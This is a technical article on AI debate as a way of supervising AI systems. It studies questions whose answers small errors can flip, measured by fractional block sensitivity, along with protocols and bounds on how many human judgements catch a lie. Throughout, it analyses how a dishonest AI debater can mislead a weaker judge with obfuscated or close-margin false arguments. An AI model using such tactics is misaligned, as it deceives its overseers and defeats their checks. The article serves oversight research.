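# Knife-edge questions in AI debate: answers that small errors can flip

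## What makes a question knife-edge, and how a debate works

A knife-edge question is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on whether some quantity is above or below a threshold, when the quantity is so close to the threshold that ordinary errors could flip the answer. Such questions come up in elections, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts. They are a particular problem for debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. The judge checks only a small part of the argument, which is poor evidence when the quantity is this close to the threshold.

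Suppose 99 papers have been published on a medical treatment, and 50 of them are sound and report a benefit. The claim that most of the papers support the treatment is then true. But if one of those 50 turns out to rest on a botched analysis, the count drops to 49 and the claim is false. The numbers come from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which uses them in an example about a modelling assumption in social science.

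### Margin and plausible error

The threshold in this example is half of 99, or 49.5 papers. The margin is the distance between the threshold and the quantity that decides the question, so here it is half a paper. If 66 of the 99 papers had supported the treatment, the margin would have been 16.5 papers, and 17 supporting papers would have to fail before the answer changed.

Whether half a paper is a small margin depends on how accurately a reader can count. The plausible error is the size of mistake one should reasonably expect, given how the quantity is measured. Suppose a careful reader misjudges one paper in twenty, sometimes passing a bad paper and sometimes failing a good one. Over 99 papers, that makes about five misjudgements, which partly cancel. If the true count is 50, this reader lands on the wrong side of the threshold roughly two times in five. If the true count is 66, the same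 reader does so less than once in ten million readings.

A question is knife-edge when its margin is no larger than the plausible error in the inputs. A 500-vote lead is large if the count could be off by 5 votes, but small if it could be off by 2,000. The size of the electorate matters only because bigger counts tend to contain bigger errors. A 500-vote lead out of ten million votes is still safe if the count is accurate to within 5.

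So a question can stop being knife-edge without any change in the facts, as when a recount cuts the error from 2,000 votes to 50. The boundary is also blurry, because the plausible error is itself an estimate and sensible people may disagree about whether a given margin exceeds it.

### How a debate proceeds

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as an answer to a practical problem: AI systems can produce work that is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the challenger, looks for the flaw. (The theoretical papers call them Alice and Bob.)

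The prover begins by dividing the claim into sub-claims, smaller statements from which the truth of the claim follows by a fixed rule. For the treatment, the sub-claims are 99 statements of the form "this paper is sound and supports the treatment", and the rule is a majority vote. The prover declares which of them are true, and the challenger picks one to contest. In some versions, the challenger instead assigns a probability to each sub-claim and the prover picks. The prover then divides the statement about that paper into new sub-claims: the trial enrolled the patients it reports, the analysis followed the plan, and the figures match the data. The challenger picks again. After a set number of divisions, called the depth and written d, the statement still in dispute is small enough for the judge to check directly. For example, it might be that a table in the paper gives the same number of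 patients as the trial's public registration. If the judge finds the statement true, the prover wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same process with software. The prover writes a large change to a program, and the challenger objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The prover traces the function step by step, and the challenger disputes one step that relies on an outside library. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running in a minute, without having read the program.

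With ten sub-claims at each division and a depth of four, the full argument has 10,000 statements at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. One can be enough because the rule is fixed, so if the prover's answer is wrong, at least one of the sub-claims must have a wrong answer too. The same is true when that sub-claim is divided, so a challenger who picks a wrong sub-claim each time ends by showing the judge a plain mistake. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compares a debate to a game of Go, which follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves and is still evidence about who the better player is.

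All of this assumes that the challenger can tell, at each division, which sub-claim is false. This held in the original theory because it gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If the true count among the 99 papers were 49 and the prover claimed 50, the challenger would know which paper was wrongly counted and point to it. Some recent theory keeps the assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) derives its results for unbounded debaters and lists bounded ones among its open problems. UK AISI calls the assumption unrealistic, which is hard to dispute because real systems run on finite hardware for a finite time, and people want debate for exactly those tasks where reading everything would take too much work.

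The useful theory therefore concerns bounded debate, in which the debaters and judge can take far fewer steps and make far fewer checks than going through the whole argument would require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an honest challenger can match the prover without much more computing power. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving added that the two debaters must also have the same know-how, as two copies of one model would, because a much stronger prover could steer the debate into arguments that the challenger cannot answer. Li and colleagues point out that a bounded challenger who suspects one bad paper among 50, but cannot tell which, has to go through all 50. This work multiplies with each further division.

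### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest prover can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available, though both may know a flaw exists. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* after running debates between people, in which dishonest debaters kept making arguments with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

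Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the prover claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, splits the range of possible divisors into intervals, and declares each one empty. The challenger knows this is false because the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. But to pick an interval that contains a factor, the challenger would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and choosing correctly at every split amounts to factoring the number. If the debaters halve the range each time, they reach a single candidate divisor after 2,048 halvings. The judge finds that it does not divide the number, so the prover appears to be right.

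The example depends on factoring being hard, and the factoring record has risen recently. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Google DeepMind's AI agents then found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, but keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Rumours in November that someone had broken RSA encryption were false, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). If RSA-2048 is factored, a longer number will work in the example, unless somebody finds a fast general method of factoring.

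Obfuscation is hard for the judge to detect because honest arguments can look the same. The honest side in the RSA example needs a proof that the Miller-Rabin test is reliable, and a dishonest opponent can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong without saying which. If the judge samples steps, every step of the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in it is evidence that it is correct. They worried more about ordinary physics questions, where they could build misleading arguments for every question they studied. Their method was to choose a sub-claim that would be true if the answer were right and about 50% likely if it were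 wrong, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat. After enough rounds, the prover has either reached something true or assumed something false without knowing where. How far the method generalises is unsettled; Barnes wrote in 2025 that it may well not work for arbitrary claims.

On a knife-edge question, a dishonest prover hardly needs a special method for obfuscating its argument. If it claims a count of 50 papers when the true count is 49, only one of its 50 sub-claims is false, and that one is hard to find if papers take a lot of work to assess.

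### Three situations that are easily confused

A close count, an even bet and a long proof are all hard for a bounded debate, but they differ in what is uncertain and in what would help.

The question of whether at least 50 of the 99 papers are sound and supportive has a definite answer, but a reader who misjudges one paper in twenty is not accurate enough to find it. Better measurement helps, such as a second reader, the original data, or, for votes, a recount. Once the error is smaller than the margin, the question is no longer knife-edge.

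The question may instead be whether the next large trial of the treatment will find a benefit, when the chance is 51%. The result cannot be measured yet because the trial has not happened, but one can ask whether a benefit is more likely than not. That question has a quantity (the probability), a threshold (50%) and a margin of one percentage point, so a forecaster whose probabilities are off by five points cannot settle it. Settling it would also help little in predicting the result, since someone who knew the chance was exactly 51% and predicted a benefit would still be wrong 49 times in 100. An election can change from one kind of question to the other overnight. On the eve of the vote, the outcome is open and the odds may be nearly even. A day later there is a definite total, which the count measures with some error.

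With a long proof, the weakness lies in the argument rather than in a quantity close to a threshold. If the only known proof has 1,000 steps and needs every one of them, a single bad step breaks it. A judge who is 99.9% sure of each step, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 37% sure of the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with honest debaters as well as dishonest ones. Two honest arguments about physics already had around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a final statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

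Only the close count and the even bet are knife-edge questions. The long proof is a fragile argument for a clear answer. Debate rules based on how a conclusion depends on its sub-claims can't be used to separate the two cases, because one wrong sub-claim is enough to overturn the result in the proof, as it is in the count of 50. Barnes argued in the same 2025 discussion that the stability Brown-Cohen and Irving require of an argument, roughly that small errors in the sub-claims barely move the conclusion, excludes any proof that needs all its steps. A prover can therefore lose even when the answer they are defending is clearly right.

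There is also more hope for the proof, since the prover may find a better argument for the same answer. For example, one can argue that a number is prime by splitting its possible divisors into intervals and claiming that no interval contains a divisor. Even when the number is prime and every claim is true, this argument is very fragile. A primality test reaches the same conclusion by a calculation short enough to check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need only one stable way of dividing a problem, however many unstable ones exist. No better argument is available for the 50 papers, because every accurate tally of them comes to 50. The most one can do is ask a different question, such as whether the treatment works, and hope that its answer is less close.

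## Measuring how easily small errors flip an answer

A single error can flip a conclusion that rests on a count of 50 papers, a long proof, or one laboratory result. With the laboratory result, everybody knows what to check, but the count is harder because the error could be in any of the 50 papers. A useful measure of fragility therefore has to combine the number of errors needed to flip the conclusion with the number of places they could be.

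Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how easily small errors can flip an answer. It comes from query complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much of an input an algorithm must read to answer a question about it. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals a quantity Scott Aaronson had defined earlier, which is roughly the number of randomly chosen entries a checker must read to verify an answer someone else has supplied. A debate judge is in much the same position as this checker, and Li and colleagues built a debate protocol around the measure in October 2026.

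### Sensitive blocks and their weights

Suppose the prover has divided a claim into q sub-claims and marked each one true or false. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that flips the conclusion when all of its marks are reversed and the others stay the same. When the prover counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself. When the prover counts 66, a block needs at least 17 of them. A block may also include papers marked unsupportive, but each one reversed adds a supporter, so the block then needs one more of the 66.

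The sensitive blocks depend on the marks as well as on the rule. If the prover marks all 1,000 steps of a proof as correct, each step is a sensitive block. If the prover instead marks only step 412 as incorrect, that step is the only sensitive block.

To get a single number out of all these blocks, give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Many choices of weights will usually do, and ρ is the smallest total among them. With tᵢ for the weight on sub-claim i:

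ρ = the smallest possible t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, the tᵢ of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

In the count of 50, each supporting paper is a block and so needs a weight of 1, which makes ρ = 50. Similarly, ρ = q when the rule is "all q sub-claims must be true" and the prover marks them all true. The proof that fails at step 412 needs a weight of 1 on that step only, so ρ = 1. The challenger can also use the weights to choose a sub-claim. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, it picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, and if the prover's conclusion is false, it finds a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

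This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the conditions on it are simple sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and Li and colleagues take the partner of this one as their definition. It puts weights on the blocks instead of the sub-claims:

ρ = the largest possible total of w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for every sub-claim i, the w_B of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

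*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two as hitting and packing. The first seeks the smallest total weight on sub-claims that gives every block at least 1, and the second seeks the largest total weight on blocks that gives every sub-claim at most 1. The total of a packing can never exceed the total of a hitting. For any permitted weights, the sub-claims in each block weigh at least 1, so the total block weight is at most the sum, over all blocks, of w_B times the weight of B's sub-claims. When that sum is regrouped by sub-claim, each tᵢ is multiplied by the total weight of the blocks containing i, which is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total of the tᵢ. A packing and a hitting with the same total are therefore both optimal, and the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such a pair exists.

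The weights have to be fractions for this to work. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that restricting the block weights to whole numbers gives ordinary block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks with no sub-claim in common. For 66 supporting papers that number is 3, since 66 papers make three separate groups of 17 with 15 left over. Restricting the weights on the papers to whole numbers instead gives the size of the smallest set of papers that touches every block. That size is 50, the number of papers a reader would have to confirm to be certain of a majority. Fractional weights of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers give 66/17, or about 3.9. For 50 supporting papers, all three methods give 50. Proving a majority beyond doubt therefore takes the same amount of work for both counts, but a challenger who picks papers at random has a much easier time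 with the 66.

### Majority votes

The calculation for 66 papers works for any majority. If the prover marks k sub-claims true and m of them would have to fail to lose the majority, then ρ = k/m. A weight of 1/m on each of the k sub-claims hits every block, and these weights total k/m. For the matching packing, we arrange the k sub-claims in a circle and give a weight of 1/m to each run of m neighbours. Each sub-claim lies in m runs, so none carries more than 1. There are k runs, so the total is also k/m.

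If a share 1/2 + δ of the sub-claims is true, then about a share δ has to fail before the answer flips, and ρ = (1/2 + δ)/δ = 1 + 1/(2δ).

| Share of sub-claims marked true | δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| two thirds | 0.17 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 6 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 11 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 51 |

Most of the increase in ρ comes in the last few percentage points before 50%. Going from a unanimous vote to a 60% majority triples ρ, while going from 55% to 51% multiplies it by almost five. The formula is inexact for small counts because it allows fractions of a sub-claim to fail. For 50 papers out of 99, it gives 100 by letting half a paper fail, but the exact answer is 50. Denying a close majority is no more stable than asserting it. A prover who says that only 49 of the 99 papers support the treatment is claiming that the other 50 do not, and one mistake among those 50 flips the answer.

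These figures use the prover's own marks, which may be false, but a dishonest prover can lower ρ only by making more false marks. When the true count is 49, claiming 50 takes one false mark and gives ρ = 50. To bring ρ down to 3.9, the prover has to claim 66, which takes 17 false marks, about a quarter of the total.

A high ρ alone does not make a question knife-edge, because ρ does not depend on how accurate the marks are. A 500-vote lead among ten million voters disappears if 250 votes switch sides, so ρ is 5,000,250 divided by 250, or about 20,000. It is about 20,000 whether the count is accurate to within 5 votes or to within 2,000.

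### Weighted sums

In a cost-benefit question, the sub-claims usually count for different amounts. Suppose a project has an agreed cost of 85, and the prover argues that it is worth doing because it will bring benefits of 40, 30 and 20. Each benefit is a separate sub-claim and counts as zero if that sub-claim is false. The benefits total 90, which leaves a margin of 5, so losing any one of them makes the project a bad deal. Each sub-claim is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 3.

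If the project costs 45, it survives the loss of any one benefit, since even without the largest the others come to 50. It does not survive the loss of two. The smallest blocks are now the three possible pairs, and a weight of 1/2 on each benefit hits them all, giving ρ = 1.5. The packing also puts 1/2 on each pair. With whole-number weights it could include only one pair, because any two pairs share a benefit. Two other costs fill in the picture:

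| Cost | Margin | Smallest failures that flip the answer | Weights on the 40, 30 and 20 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | any one benefit | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 65 | 25 | the 40 alone, or the 30 alone | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 45 | 45 | any two benefits | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 65 | the 40 and the 30 together | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

At a cost of 65, the challenger can ignore the smallest benefit, because its failure changes the answer only if another benefit fails too. At a cost of 25, the answer can change only if the largest benefit fails, so that is the only one worth checking.

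With three sub-claims, ρ cannot exceed 3, and it would still be 3 at a cost of 89.99, so a thin margin looks less troublesome than it is. An analyst would seldom find that a benefit claimed to be worth 40 is worth nothing, but might well find that it is worth 34, which is enough to flip the answer at a cost of 85. To account for such partial errors, we can divide the benefits into 90 sub-claims worth 1 each. Five of them must fail before the total no longer exceeds 85, so ρ = 90/5 = 18. At a cost of 45, the same division gives 90/45 = 2. With fine enough sub-claims, ρ is the total benefit divided by the margin. Under the coarse division, the same difficulty remains one level down, where the debaters have to settle whether the first benefit is really worth 40.

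A simpler measure of fragility would be the share of the answers that can change without changing the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this measure in *How to Avoid Debate* for a system in which a single AI proves its answers to a person without an opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the human judgements it relies on cannot change its output. Li and colleagues show that ρ is then at most about 1/ε, because equal weights on all the sub-claims are enough to hit every block. The vote of 66 papers out of 99 keeps its result after any 16 changes, which gives a bound of about 6, while the exact value is 3.9.

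The two measures differ when one sub-claim matters far more than the rest. If a conclusion depends on only one of 99 sub-claims, a single change can flip it, so it has almost no robustness, and the bound is no better than 99. But ρ is 1, since the challenger can put all the weight on the claim that matters. Chen and colleagues defend their requirement by arguing that people make mistakes, so an output that a few changed judgements would reverse does not mean much. That seems right for judgements about whether a paper is sound, but wrong for ballots that officials can count almost perfectly, where even a result with a tiny margin is meaningful.

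### From wrong answers to wrong probabilities

When the challenger assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, as in the prover-estimator version of debate, slightly wrong estimates could add up to a badly wrong conclusion. The theory addresses this with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answers to the sub-claims are drawn at random so that each is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are linked.

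The smallest ρ that satisfies this condition is the fractional block sensitivity. To see why, let p_B be the probability that the wrong answers are exactly those in the set B. The chance that sub-claim i is wrong is the total of p_B over the sets containing i, and it may not exceed ε. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is the total of p_B over the sensitive blocks. Making the conclusion as unreliable as possible is therefore the packing problem again, with a limit of ε on each sub-claim instead of 1, and the largest total is ρε. (Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but that matters only when ρε is above 1 and the bound has nothing left to rule out.)

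For the 50 papers, the worst way to draw answers is to pick one at random and make only that one wrong. Each paper then has a 98% chance of being right, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong because the 50 chances of error, at 2% each, add up to 100%. If each paper had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 64%, which is still far too high for a reliable verdict.

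The product ρε also bounds the chance of naming the wrong winner in the election. Suppose officials misread 5 ballots in ten million on average, and every ballot is equally likely to be misread. Then ε is 0.00005%, and with a ρ of about 20,000 the chance of naming the wrong winner is at most 1%. If they misread 2,000 on average, ρε is 4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. A question's answer is at risk of flipping when ε is about as large as 1/ρ.

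The bound can be very pessimistic when errors are independent. In that case, the careful reader who misjudges one paper in twenty gets a true count of 66 wrong less than once in ten million readings, while ρε is 3.9 × 5%, or about 19%. The bound is so much higher because it also covers the case in which the reader misjudges some group of 17 papers together 19% of the time, perhaps because those papers all used the same faulty data. Checking the papers one at a time would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

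### The correction of July 2026

The stability condition did not originally allow for correlated errors. The 2025 version limited conditional errors, the chance that a sub-claim is wrong given the answers to the ones before it. The July 2026 revision instead limits marginal errors, the overall chance that a sub-claim is wrong.

The difference matters even in a majority vote on three true sub-claims, where two must fail to flip the result. If each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong whatever the answers before it, the chance of two or more errors is at most 2.8%, so the conclusion is more reliable than any of the evidence for it. In a 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving described the same effect, writing that a challenger who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. But if the 10% limit applies only to marginal errors, each of the three possible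 pairs can fail together 5% of the time. Each sub-claim is then wrong exactly 10% of the time, and the conclusion is wrong 15% of the time. This equals ρε, where ρ = 1.5 because two of the three sub-claims must fail.

The marginal version matches what the prover can contest. After the challenger gives probabilities for the three sub-claims, the prover picks one, and the next round starts from its marginal probability. A dishonest challenger can put each sub-claim at 90% and still make the errors occur in pairs, which puts the conclusion at 85%. A limit on conditional errors rules this out in principle, because once the first sub-claim has failed, the next failure has a 50% chance. But no later round tests that 50%. Under the marginal version, if the challenger's figure for the conclusion is off by 15 points, the figure for at least one sub-claim must be off by 10 or more, and the prover can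 pick that one.

The correction also changes which arguments qualify. Under the marginal version, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that errors could flip, since a whole sensitive block may fail at once, with probability ε. Errors can therefore no longer shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. Barnes's objection to the older condition came from reading it as requiring them to shrink, with the error in a claim smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims. Under the new condition, a proof that needs all its steps has a ρ of q, so it is no longer excluded outright, though for a long proof that ρ may be just as prohibitive.

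The older picture holds where the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving used majority votes over pieces of evidence to prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces support the judgements at the bottom. They also said that one would need some reason to believe the pieces are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post whose argument had not yet been checked by a specialist, works out what happens when they are not. If all the pieces share a blind spot that causes an error 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces the prover adds. Weaker correlation also limits how much extra votes help. By a standard formula, n votes whose errors have a correlation of r count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so with a correlation of 0.01, even a million votes count as no more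 than 100.

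## How many checks a close claim needs

The sensitivity ρ determines how many human judgements a debate needs. Li and colleagues built a protocol around ρ, calculated how often it catches a lie, and proved that no other way of questioning the judge can do much better.

### The protocol

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on the rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion, on the depth d, and on a limit for ρ. The prover then answers the question, and each round has three steps:

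1. The prover divides the claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If the marks do not lead to the answer the prover has already given, the prover loses.
2. The challenger computes ρ for these marks. If it is above the limit, the challenger wins at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights that came out of computing ρ. The debate continues with that sub-claim and the prover's mark on it.

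After d rounds, the judge checks the statement that is left, and the prover wins if the judge agrees with the mark.

Suppose the limit is 4 and the prover marks 66 of the 99 papers as sound and supportive. Then ρ is about 3.9, and the challenger picks one of the 66 at random, with equal chances. If the prover marks only 50, ρ is 50, which is over the limit, so the debate ends. To have the claim debated at all, the organisers would have to raise the limit to 50 and run the extra debates.

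The challenger only has to understand the rule well enough to compute the weights, which takes a few lines of code for a majority vote. It doesn't need an opinion about any of the papers. Li and colleagues compare their protocol with the older prover-estimator debate, which handles the same class of arguments. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, rather than only on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, while in the older protocol the challenger's winning strategy may depend on how the prover cheats.

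### The chance of catching a lie

If the prover's main answer is false, some of its marks must be wrong, because the rule turns correct marks into the correct conclusion. Reversing exactly the wrong marks would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to ρ. The challenger therefore draws a wrong mark with probability at least 1/ρ.

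If it does, the next round also starts from a false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge faces a false statement with probability at least ρ^-d. A prover who breaks a rule to avoid this loses anyway.

Suppose every division has 99 sub-claims, the rule is always a majority vote, and the prover always marks 66 as true. If the main claim is false, at least 17 marks are wrong at the top level. Each of those 17 sub-claims needs at least 17 wrong marks below it, and so on. With three levels, the prover has made at least 4,913 false statements among the 287,496 that the challenger might reach, so a single debate has about a 1 in 59 chance of catching the lie.

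One debate is weak evidence, so the organisers have to repeat it. About ρ^d debates catch a lie 63% of the time, and three times as many catch it 95% of the time. It does not help the prover to remember earlier debates, because the bound on each one holds for any strategy. The table shows the cost for three levels with the same share of support at each:

| Share marked true at every level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
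|---|---|---|---|
| two thirds | 4 | 64 | 190 |
| 60% | 6 | 216 | 650 |
| 55% | 11 | 1,331 | 4,000 |
| 51% | 51 | 132,651 | 400,000 |

Each debate ends in one human judgement. If a judgement takes ten minutes, one person would need about four days of work to judge the debates in the first row and about 33 years to judge those in the last.

For very close counts, random debates are worse than checking every marked statement. If the prover marks 50 of 99 statements at each of three levels, a full check takes 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 judgements and leaves the judge certain. The same number of random debates has a 37% chance of missing a single lie.

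### One close step among stable ones

The chances at successive levels multiply, so the numbers of debates needed at each level multiply too. An argument with two stable divisions and one close one needs about 4 × 4 × 50 = 800 debates, compared with 125,000 if all three are close. The total is the same whether the close division comes first or last.

The published protocol does not quite deliver this saving, because it has a single limit for all levels. If the limit is 50, so that the one close step can pass, a liar can use close divisions at every level and lower the catch rate to 1 in 125,000. The challenger could fix this by multiplying the values of ρ along the path and objecting when the product exceeds 800, and the proof would work as before.

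The figure of 800 also assumes that every branch at the close level is close. One close branch among many stable ones hardly matters. Suppose 66 papers support the claim and only one of them depends on a close count of its own. A lie about the total still needs 17 false papers, and at least 16 of them are in branches where the challenger has a good chance. With two levels, the chance of catching the lie falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 16. A close count requires many more checks when the whole argument depends on it, as it does when the top-level vote is 50 to 49.

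### Why a cleverer checker does not help

To test whether any method could find a mistake with fewer judgements than drawing sub-claims at random, Li and colleagues merge the honest challenger and the judge into one checker. It sees the whole breakdown from the start, can ask the prover anything, and chooses each question based on the answers so far. To give the wrong verdict with probability at most e, even this checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgements. For an error rate of 5%, that is 58 judgements with three levels at two-thirds support, and 112,500 with three levels at 50 of 99.

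The proof compares two situations that the checker can barely tell apart. In the first, the main claim is true. In the second, reversing a set of statements at the bottom of the breakdown has made it false. Such sets are the sensitive blocks of the argument as a whole, and R is its overall sensitivity. The packing weights let us draw a block at random so that each statement is in it with probability at most 1/R. If the checker makes m judgements, its chances of looking at each statement add up to at most m, so on average it looks inside the drawn block with probability at most m/R. So for at least one block, that probability is at most m/R.

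The second situation reverses the answers in that block and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the main claim false. The checker gets the same answers as before unless it looks inside the block, so its verdict changes with probability at most m/R. A checker that errs at most 5% of the time must accept the claim at least 95% of the time in the first situation and at most 5% of the time in the second. These rates differ by at least 90 percentage points, so m must be at least 0.9R.

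We still need to show that R is at least ρ^d. By the same averaging, the top level has a block of sub-claims that gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Each of those sub-claims contains a block that gets at most 1/ρ of the attention that sub-claim gets, and so on. After d levels, the share is at most ρ^-d. In the closest case, with 50 of 99 at each of three levels, the block is a single statement. A checker who makes 1,000 judgements has less than a 1% chance of looking at the most neglected statement.

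### What the lower bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the checker can use human judgement only by asking for it, so it can't infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. With real evidence, it often can. If a checker knows that 20 papers from one laboratory are either all reliable or all unreliable, one judgement settles all 20.

In complexity theory, the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can check enormous calculations by questioning a single untrusted prover, but the method uses the internal workings of the calculation. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgement, because it would require something like the code that produces the judgement. They leave open whether a milder assumption would be enough.

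The questions at the bottom must also be distinct. If every branch ends in the same question, one judgement answers them all. This matters in practice when 50 papers all depend on one data set, because a good breakdown would make the data set a separate sub-claim.

The theorem also assumes a fixed breakdown, so it does not cover a checker who reaches the answer another way. Li and colleagues, however, describe the bound in their summary as applying to the best breakdown available. The difference matters a great deal for long proofs, which often have shorter alternatives, and much less for a count of papers, which has none.

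The bound assumes that every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ. When the divisions differ from level to level, the same proof gives the product of the levels, so an argument that takes 4 × 4 × 50 debates needs at least 720 judgements for a 5% error rate.

### Checking everything

The amount of checking described above grows rapidly with the number of levels of sub-claims. When the judge can assess the sub-claims directly, even the closest claim may be practical to check. Reading the 50 papers that the prover marked takes 50 judgements, or one long working day at ten minutes each. Two levels take 2,500 judgements, or about ten weeks, and three levels take about ten years.

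An election can be very close and still have only one level, if officials keep every ballot and can look at it again. With a 500-vote lead among ten million voters, ρ is about 20,000. If the wrong candidate has been declared the winner, at least 250 of the ballots credited to that candidate must be miscounted, and a random sample of 60,000 of the credited ballots has a 95% chance of containing at least one miscounted ballot. Checking 60,000 ballots is a lot of work, but far less than a full recount.

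### Writing the whole argument out

The ρ^d term arises because the challenger doesn't know where the error is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the debaters are all-powerful, and the term nearly disappears. The prover writes down the result of every step of a calculation, the challenger names one wrong step, and the judge reads the step's address and three more bits. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits in total, however close the final count is.

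Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, showed that if the prover writes out an argument of T steps in full, the honest debater needs time that grows only slightly faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes the same number of judgements however long the argument is. One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract, of which a human rater would read only a few sentences.

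Somebody has to write the whole argument and somebody has to read it, and it must be one that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. With q sub-claims at each of d levels, the honest side's work grows as q^d, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. Whether it is feasible depends on the depth. With 99 sub-claims at each level, three levels make 970,299 statements, which is too many for a person but not for an AI system, and ten levels make about 9 × 10^19.

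The challenger must also predict what the judge would say about each statement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume that the debaters can do this very accurately, and suggest that this may overestimate real systems. Small prediction errors matter a lot on a close question. Suppose the prover has made one false statement among 125,000, and the challenger predicts the judge correctly 99% of the time. It will probably suspect the false statement, but it will also suspect about 1,250 true ones. If it picks one of its suspects at random, it wins about once in 1,250 debates, which is a hundred times as often as if it guessed blindly but still far too rarely to settle the question.

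The same paper has a second protocol for judgements that vary from person to person, so that each question has a probability of a "yes" instead of a fixed answer. The number of judgements the judge needs grows as K², where K limits how much small changes in the judgements can affect the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many answers, which small errors barely affect, with whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, which a single error can reverse. They consider the second question almost meaningless when the answers come from people.

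A close count is more like the odd-or-even question than like the average. If each of 50 needed papers has a 0.1% chance of failing, the majority fails about 5% of the time, which is 50 times that rate, so K is about 50. K² is then about 2,500, but there are only 99 papers to read.

### Doing without an honest opponent

All of these debates assume that one of the two AI systems plays honestly. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption and let the checker question a single prover. In their simplest protocol, the prover does the whole calculation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers, so it cannot change them later. It then proves that these answers lead to the stated result. The checker picks some of the answers at random and compares them with real human judgements.

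Random checking works if the calculation is ε-robust, meaning that a false result requires more than a share ε of the answers to be false. If the result is false, 2/ε random checks miss every false answer less than 14% of the time. With three levels and 66 of 99 marked true at each, a liar has to falsify 4,913 of 970,299 answers, so ε is about 0.5% and the checker needs about 400 judgements. A challenger in a debate would need only about 120 for the same confidence, because it draws only from the answers marked true. With 50 of 99 at every level, one false answer is enough to make the result false, and random checking saves no work.

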